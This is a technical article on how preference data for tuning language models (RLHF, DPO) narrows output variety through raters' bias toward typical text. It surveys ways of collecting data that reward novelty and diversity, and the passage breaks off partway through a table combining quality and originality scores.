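# Collecting preference data that rewards novelty and variety in language models

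## How preference data teaches a model to favour typical text

Preference data are records of which of several responses to the same prompt a human rater judged better, or of the scores the rater gave them. Developers use these records to tune a base model, which has only learned to predict text, until it produces the kind of answer that raters choose. This tuning makes the model more useful, but it also narrows what the model writes. A user who asks a tuned model the same open question ten times tends to get ten versions of one answer. The raters' judgments may be part of the cause, since raters seem to favour familiar text, and researchers have begun to propose other ways of collecting these judgments.

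This narrowing is usually called mode collapse, which means that a tuned model's outputs concentrate on a few responses although many good ones exist. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the example of a tuned model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and replied each time that the coffee went to the police because it "got mugged". Their request to name a US state is more telling because all fifty answers are equally correct, yet California made up about 95% of the replies and Texas nearly all of the rest.

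The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites work by Yang and Holtzman on the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next steps at each point in a text, which falls from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 after tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found smaller changes. They had two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories at successive stages of training. They then measured each story's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that another model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the story. When the other family's base model supplied the probabilities, stories from OLMo-2's tuned stages were 7 to 9% less surprising than those from its base model, and stories from Zephyr's tuned stages were 24 to 25% less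 surprising than those from its base model.

### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

Collection begins with a prompt, such as a request for a coffee joke. A model writes two or more candidate responses. Teams try to use a recent version of the model they are training, because different models have different patterns in their text, and data from a closely related model is more useful for later training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater reads the candidates and records a preference, most often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Much of that detail goes unused. Anthropic's early project, for example, collected answers on an eight-point scale and then reduced each one to a binary signal, A or B, before training on it. A response can also be preferred without being good, because the rater only compares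 it with the other candidates.

A reward model turns these choices into scores. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of A being preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If jokes A and B have equal scores, A has an even chance of being picked. That chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It doesn't take the raters' reasons into account, so A's score goes up in the same way whether they picked it because it was funnier or because it read smoothly and sounded like other jokes they knew.

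The language model then writes responses, receives scores for them, and shifts towards whatever scores well. With nothing to hold it back it would wander into odd text that happens to exploit the reward model's errors, so the training objective includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from its starting point:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the responses that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises π for departing from π_ref. This objective has an exact solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof, which shows that the objective is strictly concave in π, so setting its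 derivative to zero finds the single maximum.

π_tuned(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the tuned model is the starting model with every response reweighted by its reward. Because β is usually well below 1, dividing the reward by it turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. Solving the equation above for the reward gives r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the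 Z terms cancel. This gives the probability of the rater's choice in terms of just the model in training and the starting model, and DPO raises that probability pair by pair. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the result to ordinary supervised learning. A bias in the raters' choices therefore passes through one fewer stage, but it still pushes the model toward that optimum.

### Originality, novelty and diversity

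A rater usually sees two responses, but mode collapse is visible only across many. Originality, novelty and diversity, which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, therefore need separate definitions. Originality is a rater's rating of how unusual a response is. Novelty is how much a response differs from a stated reference set, such as the model's other outputs for the same prompt. Diversity is how much the members of a set differ from one another, so a single response can't have it.

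Suppose a model answers ten requests for a coffee joke with the same line, that cold brew is coffee on a gap year. A rater who sees the line once may well find it fresh and rate it highly for originality. But compared with the model's other nine answers it has no novelty, and the set of ten has no diversity. If the mugging pun replaces one of the ten, the set becomes slightly more diverse. The pun is highly novel compared with the other nine answers, though a rater who has heard it many times will call it stale. Compared with a large collection of jokes from the web, the pun is not novel.

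None of the three measures quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that creativity is usually defined as novelty together with value, and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. The most probable text is dull, and text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent. So a rater who rejects an unusual response may have a good reason, which makes a bias towards typical text hard to measure.

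### The typicality-bias equation

*Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, offers a formal account of how raters' taste could produce mode collapse. Its starting point is psychology. People come to like what they have met before (the mere-exposure effect), and they tend to take text that is easy to process for truer and better than it is. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tendency typicality bias, and write the reward as

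r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the response's true merit. The second uses the log probability that a base model gives the response as a proxy for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. The last term is noise, which in this formulation depends only on the prompt.

Substituting this reward into the optimum takes two lines of algebra. The exponential of (α log π_ref) / β is π_ref raised to the power α/β, and it merges with the π_ref that already stands in the formula. The noise is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels against the same factor in Z. The result is

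π_tuned(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ equals 1 and the tuned model keeps the base model's probabilities, adjusted for merit. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which increases large probabilities relative to small ones, as sampling at a lower temperature does. Responses to a factual question differ a good deal in merit, and this may outweigh typicality. When the request is for a joke or a story, many responses have about equal merit, so the exponential term hardly varies among them and the tuned model favours the more typical ones.

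In the formula, a larger β also brings γ back towards 1, so raising β is a possible remedy that leaves the data unchanged. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a substantially larger KL weight in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The penalty delayed collapse, but accuracy ended up much lower because the model stayed too close to where it had started. The trade-off could be milder or more severe in creative writing.

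The derivation uses the same π_ref as the measure of typicality and as the starting model. But preference tuning commonly starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), which differs from the base model that defines typicality. The bias then multiplies the starting model's probabilities by the base model's raised to the power α/β, which still favours typical text but no longer simply sharpens one distribution. Even removing the bias would not guarantee variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards collapse.

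### The test on HelpSteer

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues needed data in which raters had scored merit and overall preference separately. They found it in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 raters in the United States scored every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters judged each response on its own rather than comparing them side by side.

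Zhang and colleagues used these scores to build 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They counted the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner, then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to see how well the difference in typicality predicted the winner. They measured typicality as average log-likelihood per token under a base model. The coefficient on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning. When they used all 28,283 same-prompt pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

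Most preference datasets lack a separate rating for correctness, so Zhang and colleagues apply a cruder test to four more of them in the paper's appendix. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, they counted how often the preferred response was also the one to which a base model gave the higher likelihood. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was therefore always above chance, though only slightly at the low end, and the test doesn't control for other differences between the responses. Also, not all the labels come from people. GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback, and Skywork's come from a mix of sources.

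The HelpSteer result is the stronger evidence, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Wang and colleagues define correctness as the inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors, and coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 in their data and at 0.50 in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024). To measure their own models' coherence automatically, Wang and colleagues used perplexity under a base model, which is another form of average log-likelihood per token. Zhang and colleagues interpret that log-likelihood as typicality, so some of α may reflect raters rewarding real merit, such as clarity. Adding the dataset's coherence rating for each response to the regression would be a natural check.

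What the raters were reading also matters. Wang and colleagues deliberately included many prompts that ask for a summary, a rewrite, a classification, or an answer drawn from a supplied text, and an unusual summary is often a worse one. The argument that typicality bias is a cause of dull fiction relies on an α estimated from this dataset, in which fiction is only a small part.

Nik Khah and Bahreini offer some evidence on fiction, though from model judges rather than human raters. They asked base and tuned 7-billion-parameter models which of two stories was better, holding length constant. The OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable story by about 6 percentage points for each unit of difference in surprise per token. The HelpSteer α of 0.57 would imply roughly 14 points near an even split. Zephyr's base model showed no clear preference. Small models are a poor substitute for human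 judges, but the result is a reason not to apply the HelpSteer figure to stories unchanged.

Their work on the writers also complicates the account, because it suggests that preference data is one contributor among several. With the other family's base model as the reader, almost all of the drop in surprise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used, and DPO reversed a little of it. DPO did make the stories more familiar by another measure, their surprise under the family's own trained model minus their surprise under its base model. For OLMo-2, this difference fell from −0.12 after fine-tuning to −0.57 after DPO, where a lower figure means more familiar.

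### Three equally good jokes

A small example makes the equation concrete. Suppose a base model has three coffee jokes of equal merit and tells joke A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Take α as 0.6, close to the HelpSteer estimates, and β as 0.1, a common setting in DPO. Then γ = 1 + 0.6/0.1 = 7. Raise each probability to the seventh power and divide by the total:

| | Base model | Tuned, γ = 7 | Tuned, γ = 1.3 |
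|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Joke B | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Joke C | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Chance that two requests bring different jokes | 62% | 6% | 59% |

With γ at 7, variety is nearly gone, although the raters would have ranked all three jokes equal on merit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same optimum to derive a guarantee against mode collapse, in the sense that every response with a nonzero probability at the start still has one at the end. Joke C meets that guarantee, but a user would see it only about once in 600 requests. The responses that survive can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several responses with their probabilities, instead of one response, they recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing.

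The γ of 7 is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α on likelihood per token, while the equation uses the likelihood of the whole response. For a joke of 20 tokens, the per-token version divides α by 20, which gives γ = 1 + 0.6/(20 × 0.1) = 1.3. Little changes at that value, as the last column shows. Jokes this close in probability are almost equally typical per token, so a per-token bias hardly distinguishes between them.

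The preference for typical text has a larger effect when responses differ in style throughout. By the HelpSteer estimate, when two responses are one standard deviation apart in typicality, the more typical one has 1.42 times the odds of winning, a mild advantage of about 59 wins in 100. At the optimum, tuning with β = 0.1 raises this factor to the tenth power, so the more typical response becomes about 33 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was in the starting model. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the figure of 33 again illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. But the mechanism explains how a preference that raters would barely notice in themselves could come to dominate what a model writes.

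### What a collector of data can change

Developers can choose how to set up most of the pipeline described above. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build such data, classifies preference evaluation by who or what does the judging, how fine-grained the judgment is, and how many objectives it covers. Developers who want to preserve variety need to consider more than these three choices.

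- The candidates: a rater cannot choose an unusual joke that nobody has put in front of them.
- The question: "Which is better?" leaves each rater to trade surprise against polish privately, and the record shows only the outcome.
- The rater: someone who reads jokes for a living has a different sense of what is stale.
- The working conditions, meaning the instructions, the time allowed and the screen on which the work takes place.
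- The aggregation: if six raters in ten prefer A, a majority label erases the four who liked B.
- The unit judged: ten copies of one joke look fine one at a time and absurd side by side.
- The reference set: a score for novelty depends on whether the comparison is with the model's own earlier outputs, with human writing, or with the other candidates on the screen.

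## Choosing which responses raters see

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown, so preference data contain nothing about kinds of response that were never shown. If 5% of a model's replies to a prompt are of an unusual kind, four independently generated candidates have an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of including at least one. For a kind that makes up 0.5% of replies, the chance is about 2%, and a team would need 139 candidates to have an even chance of getting one.

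Tuning makes this worse. In the coffee joke example, joke C had a probability of 20% in the base model, so 59% of sets of four candidates would include it. In the tuned model with γ at 7, fewer than 1% would. Candidates usually come from a recent version of the model being trained, so each round of tuning can leave raters with fewer unusual candidates in the next round.

Preference data also misrepresent what raters want when the kind of response they prefer is missing from the candidates. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular reply, and the data don't record that this rater wanted a religious one.

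Candidates that barely differ also waste raters' effort. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work through a case in which the quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution, and raters order two responses correctly more often the further apart they are in quality. The raters get about 67% of pairs right when the spread is narrow and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. But this argument concerns differences in quality, and two very different jokes can be equally funny. In that case, the label records one rater's taste.

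### What the usual candidates leave out

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mainly at Meta, measured the gap between what people choose and what models produce. They used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy and tolerance).

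The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four responses. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one in between. About 70% of the prompts used the two dimensions above. People's choices varied widely within every country, and the pattern looked similar across countries.

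The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. A model judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the balanced response participants had seen. On responses the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80 to 91% of the time. In English, all 21 models' answers were almost entirely secular-rational and self-expressive, and the region of values they covered included only 41% of the participants. Sets of four responses sampled from one model at a temperature of 1 included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, on average across models. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every prompt, the 15% would mean a chance of about 4% per response, close to the first case in the arithmetic above.

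Survey participants picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where random choice would give 25%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues leave these choices out of their main analysis because the default usually gave participants a second secular or self-expressive option. Including them shifted the scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational. The default may have been popular because it was better written or because raters favour typical text, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. The results show that many people want answers that models rarely offer, but not that most people want them most of the time.

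### Higher temperature and different wording

The simplest way to get more varied candidates is to raise the temperature, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that coverage of the four values did not rise steadily with temperature. One of their examples suggests that this is because randomness can change a few words of a reply without changing the idea. When they gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, all four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

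In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of repetition on a larger scale. They had 25 models write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how similar the responses were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one request was above 0.8. They then raised the temperature to 2 and added min-p sampling, which limits the incoherence that higher temperatures tend to cause by discarding tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one. Even so, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

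This test is limited evidence about sampling methods in general. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point to a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected, which showed no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. They also tried changing the request instead of the sampler. Fifteen models wrote metaphors on twelve topics, first from a plain request and then from rewordings, such as one that casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a model could sort by idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and they did not measure whether quality held up. A team could use such rewordings to produce candidates and still show raters the plain request,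 but it should expect less repetition of the most common idea rather than many new ideas.

### Base models and human writers

If one of the four candidates came from the base model, joke C would appear in about a fifth of the sets. But a base model asked for a coffee joke may write a second request, switch to a forum argument or stop making sense halfway through.

Raters will rightly reject such text, but the reward model then learns only that fluent writing beats broken writing, which it could learn from any similar pair. Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to avoid such uneven pairs. Their estimate of the reward difference becomes less precise as one response becomes almost certain to win, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. But they also find that wider gaps produce cleaner labels, so a useful pair needs a moderate gap in reward.

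Weak candidates could do harm, because if most of the unusual text that raters see is also broken, the reward model may learn to penalize unusualness itself. A team can filter out incoherent text first, although a filter that measures coherence by the text's likelihood would discard the unusual jokes too. It can also show the base model a few example answers before the request. The team would have to test how much these steps help, because the case against base-model candidates here is based on how such models work, not on a measured comparison.

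People can write responses that no model in the pool would produce. Some preference datasets consist of human text, including one drawn from Reddit and another from Stack Overflow. But forum replies only answer questions that forum users asked, so a team with its own prompts has to commission the writing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this on a small scale before their survey. They asked about 200 people in each country to write the replies they would have liked, and used the answers to help decide which dimensions of values to study.

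Commissioning writing takes longer than choosing among responses, and a team can no longer assume that a person wrote what it receives. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses. Writing that does come from people differs from model text in style as well as ideas, so a rater may choose or reject it for its style rather than its ideas.

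### Selecting a varied pair before anyone labels it

Generating responses costs less than having people rate them, so a team can generate many and show raters only a few. *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) proposes a method of this kind, called AEPO. A model writes up to 128 responses to each prompt, and AEPO picks a small subset, two in the paper's experiments, for raters to label. AEPO selects responses before any labelling, whereas other methods choose training pairs by novelty afterwards.

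A large pool goes some way towards solving the problem of rare responses. A kind with a probability of 0.5% has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once among 128 draws, compared with 2% among four. AEPO must still select it, and the selection rule has two parts that pull in opposite directions. For two responses A and B, the rule maximises

s(A) + s(B) − λ × u(A, B)

Here u(A, B) is the similarity of the two responses, s is a response's average similarity to the rest of the pool, and λ sets how much diversity counts. Jinnai and Honda use s as a stand-in for quality because, in tasks such as translation, the response that most resembles the others is usually good.

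In creative writing, s looks a lot like typicality. Suppose that most of the pool consists of mugging puns. Two of these puns each have an s of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while an unusual joke has an s of 0.45 and a similarity of 0.45 to either pun. With λ at 0, the two puns score 1.6 and a pun paired with the unusual joke scores 1.25, so raters see two puns. The puns still win with λ at 0.5, by 1.15 to 1.03, but the mixed pair wins with λ at 1, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the weight is too low, the method adds a preference for typical text before raters see any responses.

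The experiments support a substantial weight on diversity. Jinnai and Honda trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and kept the number of labels fixed. When they labelled two random responses per prompt, the trained model beat its starting version in 57 to 58% of comparisons. AEPO reached only 55% with λ, the weight on diversity, at 0, but 60% with λ at 0.5 or 1. Under a second scoring model, its advantage over random pairs was smaller, at about one percentage point. Labelling all 128 responses to every prompt and keeping the best and worst reached 67%, but required 64 times as many labels.

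A reward model supplied all of these labels in place of human raters, and other reward models scored the results. Jinnai and Honda showed that diverse pairs can produce a model with better answers from the same number of labels, but they did not measure whether its answers were more varied.

### Generating the candidates together

Every method described so far draws candidates independently, so the model can't avoid repeating an answer. In negatively correlated sampling, the model generates the candidates together, so that including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues do this with a single instruction to write four responses "that represent diverse values".

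GPT-4o now offered the procrastinating user four different kinds of help. One reply treated the chat as a needed break, one steered the user back to the task, one suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and one remarked that life isn't all about productivity. On the survey's prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction mentions neither value, so the models could evidently produce such answers all along but rarely did so by default.

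To test whether better candidates improve learning, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset that covers conversations about values. They built three versions of the data that differed only in the source of the candidates: responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote independently, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together. A model judge then labelled the candidate that best expressed a chosen value, and the researchers tuned models on those labels. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge found that the tuned model expressed the value more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means the model learned nothing.

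| Value to learn | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, candidates written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report a rise from near chance to around 70–90% across the fine-tuning methods, except for secular-rational values, which reached only 55 to 70%. The DPO runs give the cleanest comparison. In the reinforcement-learning runs, models trained on independently drawn candidates tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often gave them a larger KL penalty, which may itself have held back learning.

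One important limit of these experiments is that a model judge both supplied the labels and graded the results. This is a fair way to test whether the candidates let a fixed preference show. But the judge considered only one named value, whereas people also weigh how well a response reads, and in the survey they often preferred the default. Human choices would probably give a weaker signal.

The second limit matters more for variety. The experiments tested whether training could steer a model towards a value, but a model that has learned traditional values perfectly could still give the same traditional answer every time. Testing for variety would mean asking the tuned model the same question repeatedly and comparing its answers. The instruction also specifies different values, which may do little for requests where variety depends on something else. A team that wants fresh jokes would need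 to ask for different premises or forms, and would rely on the model's judgment of what counts as different.

The researchers then collected people's choices in an open dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three responses that the model had written together and one default answer. In later turns, the model wrote all four together. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts. A labelling company paid the raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Writing the candidates together adds little to these costs, since it takes one extra instruction to one model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues consider their evidence for the method weaker than their evidence of the problem, and expect the most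 meaningful test to come from later work that uses the dataset.

### Pooling several models

Taking each candidate response from a different model, as many teams do, may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description. Two models from the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses appeared to fall into two groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

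In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues disputed how much these figures show. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, though they describe this as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Sensible answers to the same question will be far more similar than responses to unrelated prompts, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of them were above 0.8. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what we would expect from responses with different ideas.

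Some of the effect remains after this comparison. In the min-p test, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, which is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Neither team has a human baseline, so we don't know whether responses from a thousand people would have been much more varied. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

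They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, and others used sculptors, pickpockets, fires and glaciers. In 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% a weaver. Most responses did share one idea, then, although they did not fall into two groups. The shared idea is the more useful finding for a team that collects preferences, because a second or third model will probably also compare time to a river.

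The rarer metaphors in the new responses came mostly from five models that tended to list several metaphors per response. The responses compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in responses with more than one metaphor. This is consistent with the case for having a model write several candidates together, since a model that has just compared time to a river may be less likely to use that comparison again.

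In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested pooling answers from different models. They asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests. The score was the total quality of the distinct answers, as rated by a reward model, divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. The best single model scored 23.8%, and pooling the two best models raised this to 25.6%. Picking a model at random for each request scored 18.1%, while picking the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%. On a second, curated set of questions, pooling the best two lowered the score slightly, from 47.0% to 45.6%.

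Different models therefore have different strengths, but a team gains little from pooling them unless it knows which model suits which prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a program to make that choice, and it reached 26.3%. On held-out requests, the best single model gave more varied answers than randomly chosen models (about 43 distinct answers out of 50, compared with about 28), but their average quality was lower (3.0, compared with 3.7).

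Pooling candidates from several models remains a reasonable supplement. In the PRISM experiment, candidates from 21 models worked somewhat better than independent draws from one model for teaching traditional and survival values, but no better for the other two values. A single model that wrote its candidates together did better than the 21-model pool on every value in the table. Using one model also lets a team draw every candidate from a recent version of the model being trained. A team that still wants several models should count the distinct ideas in each set of candidates, because the number of models is a poor guide to how much choice the rater has.

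## Asking about originality separately from quality

Suppose several raters score two stories from 1 to 5 for quality and originality. Story A is polished and familiar, and averages 4 for quality and 2 for originality. Story B is almost as polished and much fresher, and averages 3.7 for quality and 4 for originality. If a team only asks which story is better, most raters may pick A. The team will then record that A won, but not that it was ahead by 0.3 on quality and behind by 2 on originality.

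People can report how much they weigh creativity against other qualities. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants picked a favourite response and then rated, from 1 to 100, how much each of several reasons had mattered to their choice. Good writing and coherence averaged 82.5, being factual and informative 79.3, and being creative and inspiring 62.1. Creativity might count for more in requests for fiction than in PRISM's many conversations about values.

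### Forms with separate scales

The obvious remedy is to ask raters to score each attribute separately. The HelpSteer form has five scales but none for originality. Open Assistant, an open dataset built by volunteers, has scales for quality, creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between its creativity and quality scores, which means the two share about 12% of their variance. The rest of the variance in creativity scores could be information that quality ratings miss, or noise.

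When originality and quality are scored separately, the developer decides how to trade them off and may not favour originality. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses that match requested scores. By default, they requested the maximum for every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0. They argue that creativity and humour help in a story but can do harm in formal business writing. A team with separate scores could change those settings for each kind of prompt.

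The wording of each question also matters. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) describes a form for comparing visual ideas proposed by text-only models. Raters see two anonymous responses in random order and judge usefulness, expressiveness and novelty separately. For novelty, they pick the response that better avoids the usual clichés for the task while still making sense for the brief. Requiring the response to make sense keeps nonsense from being chosen, but it also makes the novelty score partly dependent on quality. The extra questions also give raters more work. Three raters judging six pairs for each of 40 tasks make 720 comparisons, or 2,160 judgments with three questions per comparison.

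### The halo effect

Separate scales for originality and quality help only if raters can judge the two separately. Psychologists call it the halo effect when one overall impression influences every specific rating, an idea that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Thorndike's work of 1920. A rater who enjoys a story's smooth prose may also score it higher for originality. Typicality bias would then affect the originality scale, which the team added to avoid that bias.

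Ratings of AI responses show signs of this. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people gave slightly higher creativity ratings to responses with lists and headings (a coefficient of 0.06) and slightly lower ones to responses with refusal language (−0.06). Both features shifted helpfulness ratings in the same directions and by similar amounts. This looks like a halo effect, since a heading doesn't make an idea more original, although a list may contain more ideas.

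A high correlation between two scales does not prove that the halo is misleading. *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, but wrong answers are in fact less helpful. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of selection interviews, makes the same distinction. An overall impression can accurately predict the specific qualities, and correcting for it may then do more harm than good.

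A better test is to remove from one scale what the other predicts and examine what remains. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* regressed ratings of psychopathy on ratings of attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness and masculinity, then tested whether the residuals still depended on whose face the raters were seeing. They did, but the person shown accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variance. A team collecting preferences could likewise regress originality on quality and check whether different raters' residuals agree. If they don't, the originality scale adds little but noise.

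The team should run this test on individual responses, because averaging scores makes scales look more alike than they are. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), one scale correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.67 across 776 conversations. After averaging by model, its correlation rose to 0.95, the lowest of any scale.

An experiment can measure the halo more directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests language models by having them rate one attribute of something, with and without a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute. With human raters, a team could show one group a story in clumsy sentences and another group the same story in clean ones. Both versions have the same plot, so their ideas should get the same originality score, and any difference is halo.

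Agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo, because they can share the same bias. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed but their scores still showed halo. It also cites evidence that the order of the criteria affects halo, which is a reason to vary the order or collect each scale in a separate pass. The same precaution applies to model judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT models scored several attributes of a summary in one output, earlier scores biased later ones enough to reduce accuracy.

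Calling the scale "creativity" brings a different problem. Creativity is supposed to combine originality with value, but raters may judge little besides originality. In *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, people proposed unusual uses for everyday objects, and ratings of the ideas' creativity correlated with their novelty at 0.93 and with their usefulness at −0.28. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* notes that evaluators give originality more weight in laboratory tasks like this one, and usefulness more weight in applied settings.

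Novelty and usefulness had a correlation of −0.40 in the study of everyday objects, but *Stage 2 Registered Report Personal factors and group creative outcomes*, a meta-analysis of group work, found a positive correlation of 0.47, from only two studies. A team should therefore measure the relationship on its own prompts rather than assume a fixed trade-off.

### Turning two scores into one label

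DPO trains on pairs with a winner and a loser, so the quality and originality scores have to be combined into one label. A third story, C, could be incoherent but unlike anything the raters have seen. It would score 1 for quality and 5 for originality.

| | Quality | Originality | Equal-weight sum | Product | Most original with quality of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Second |
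| Story B | 3.7 | 4 | 7.7 | 14.8 | First |
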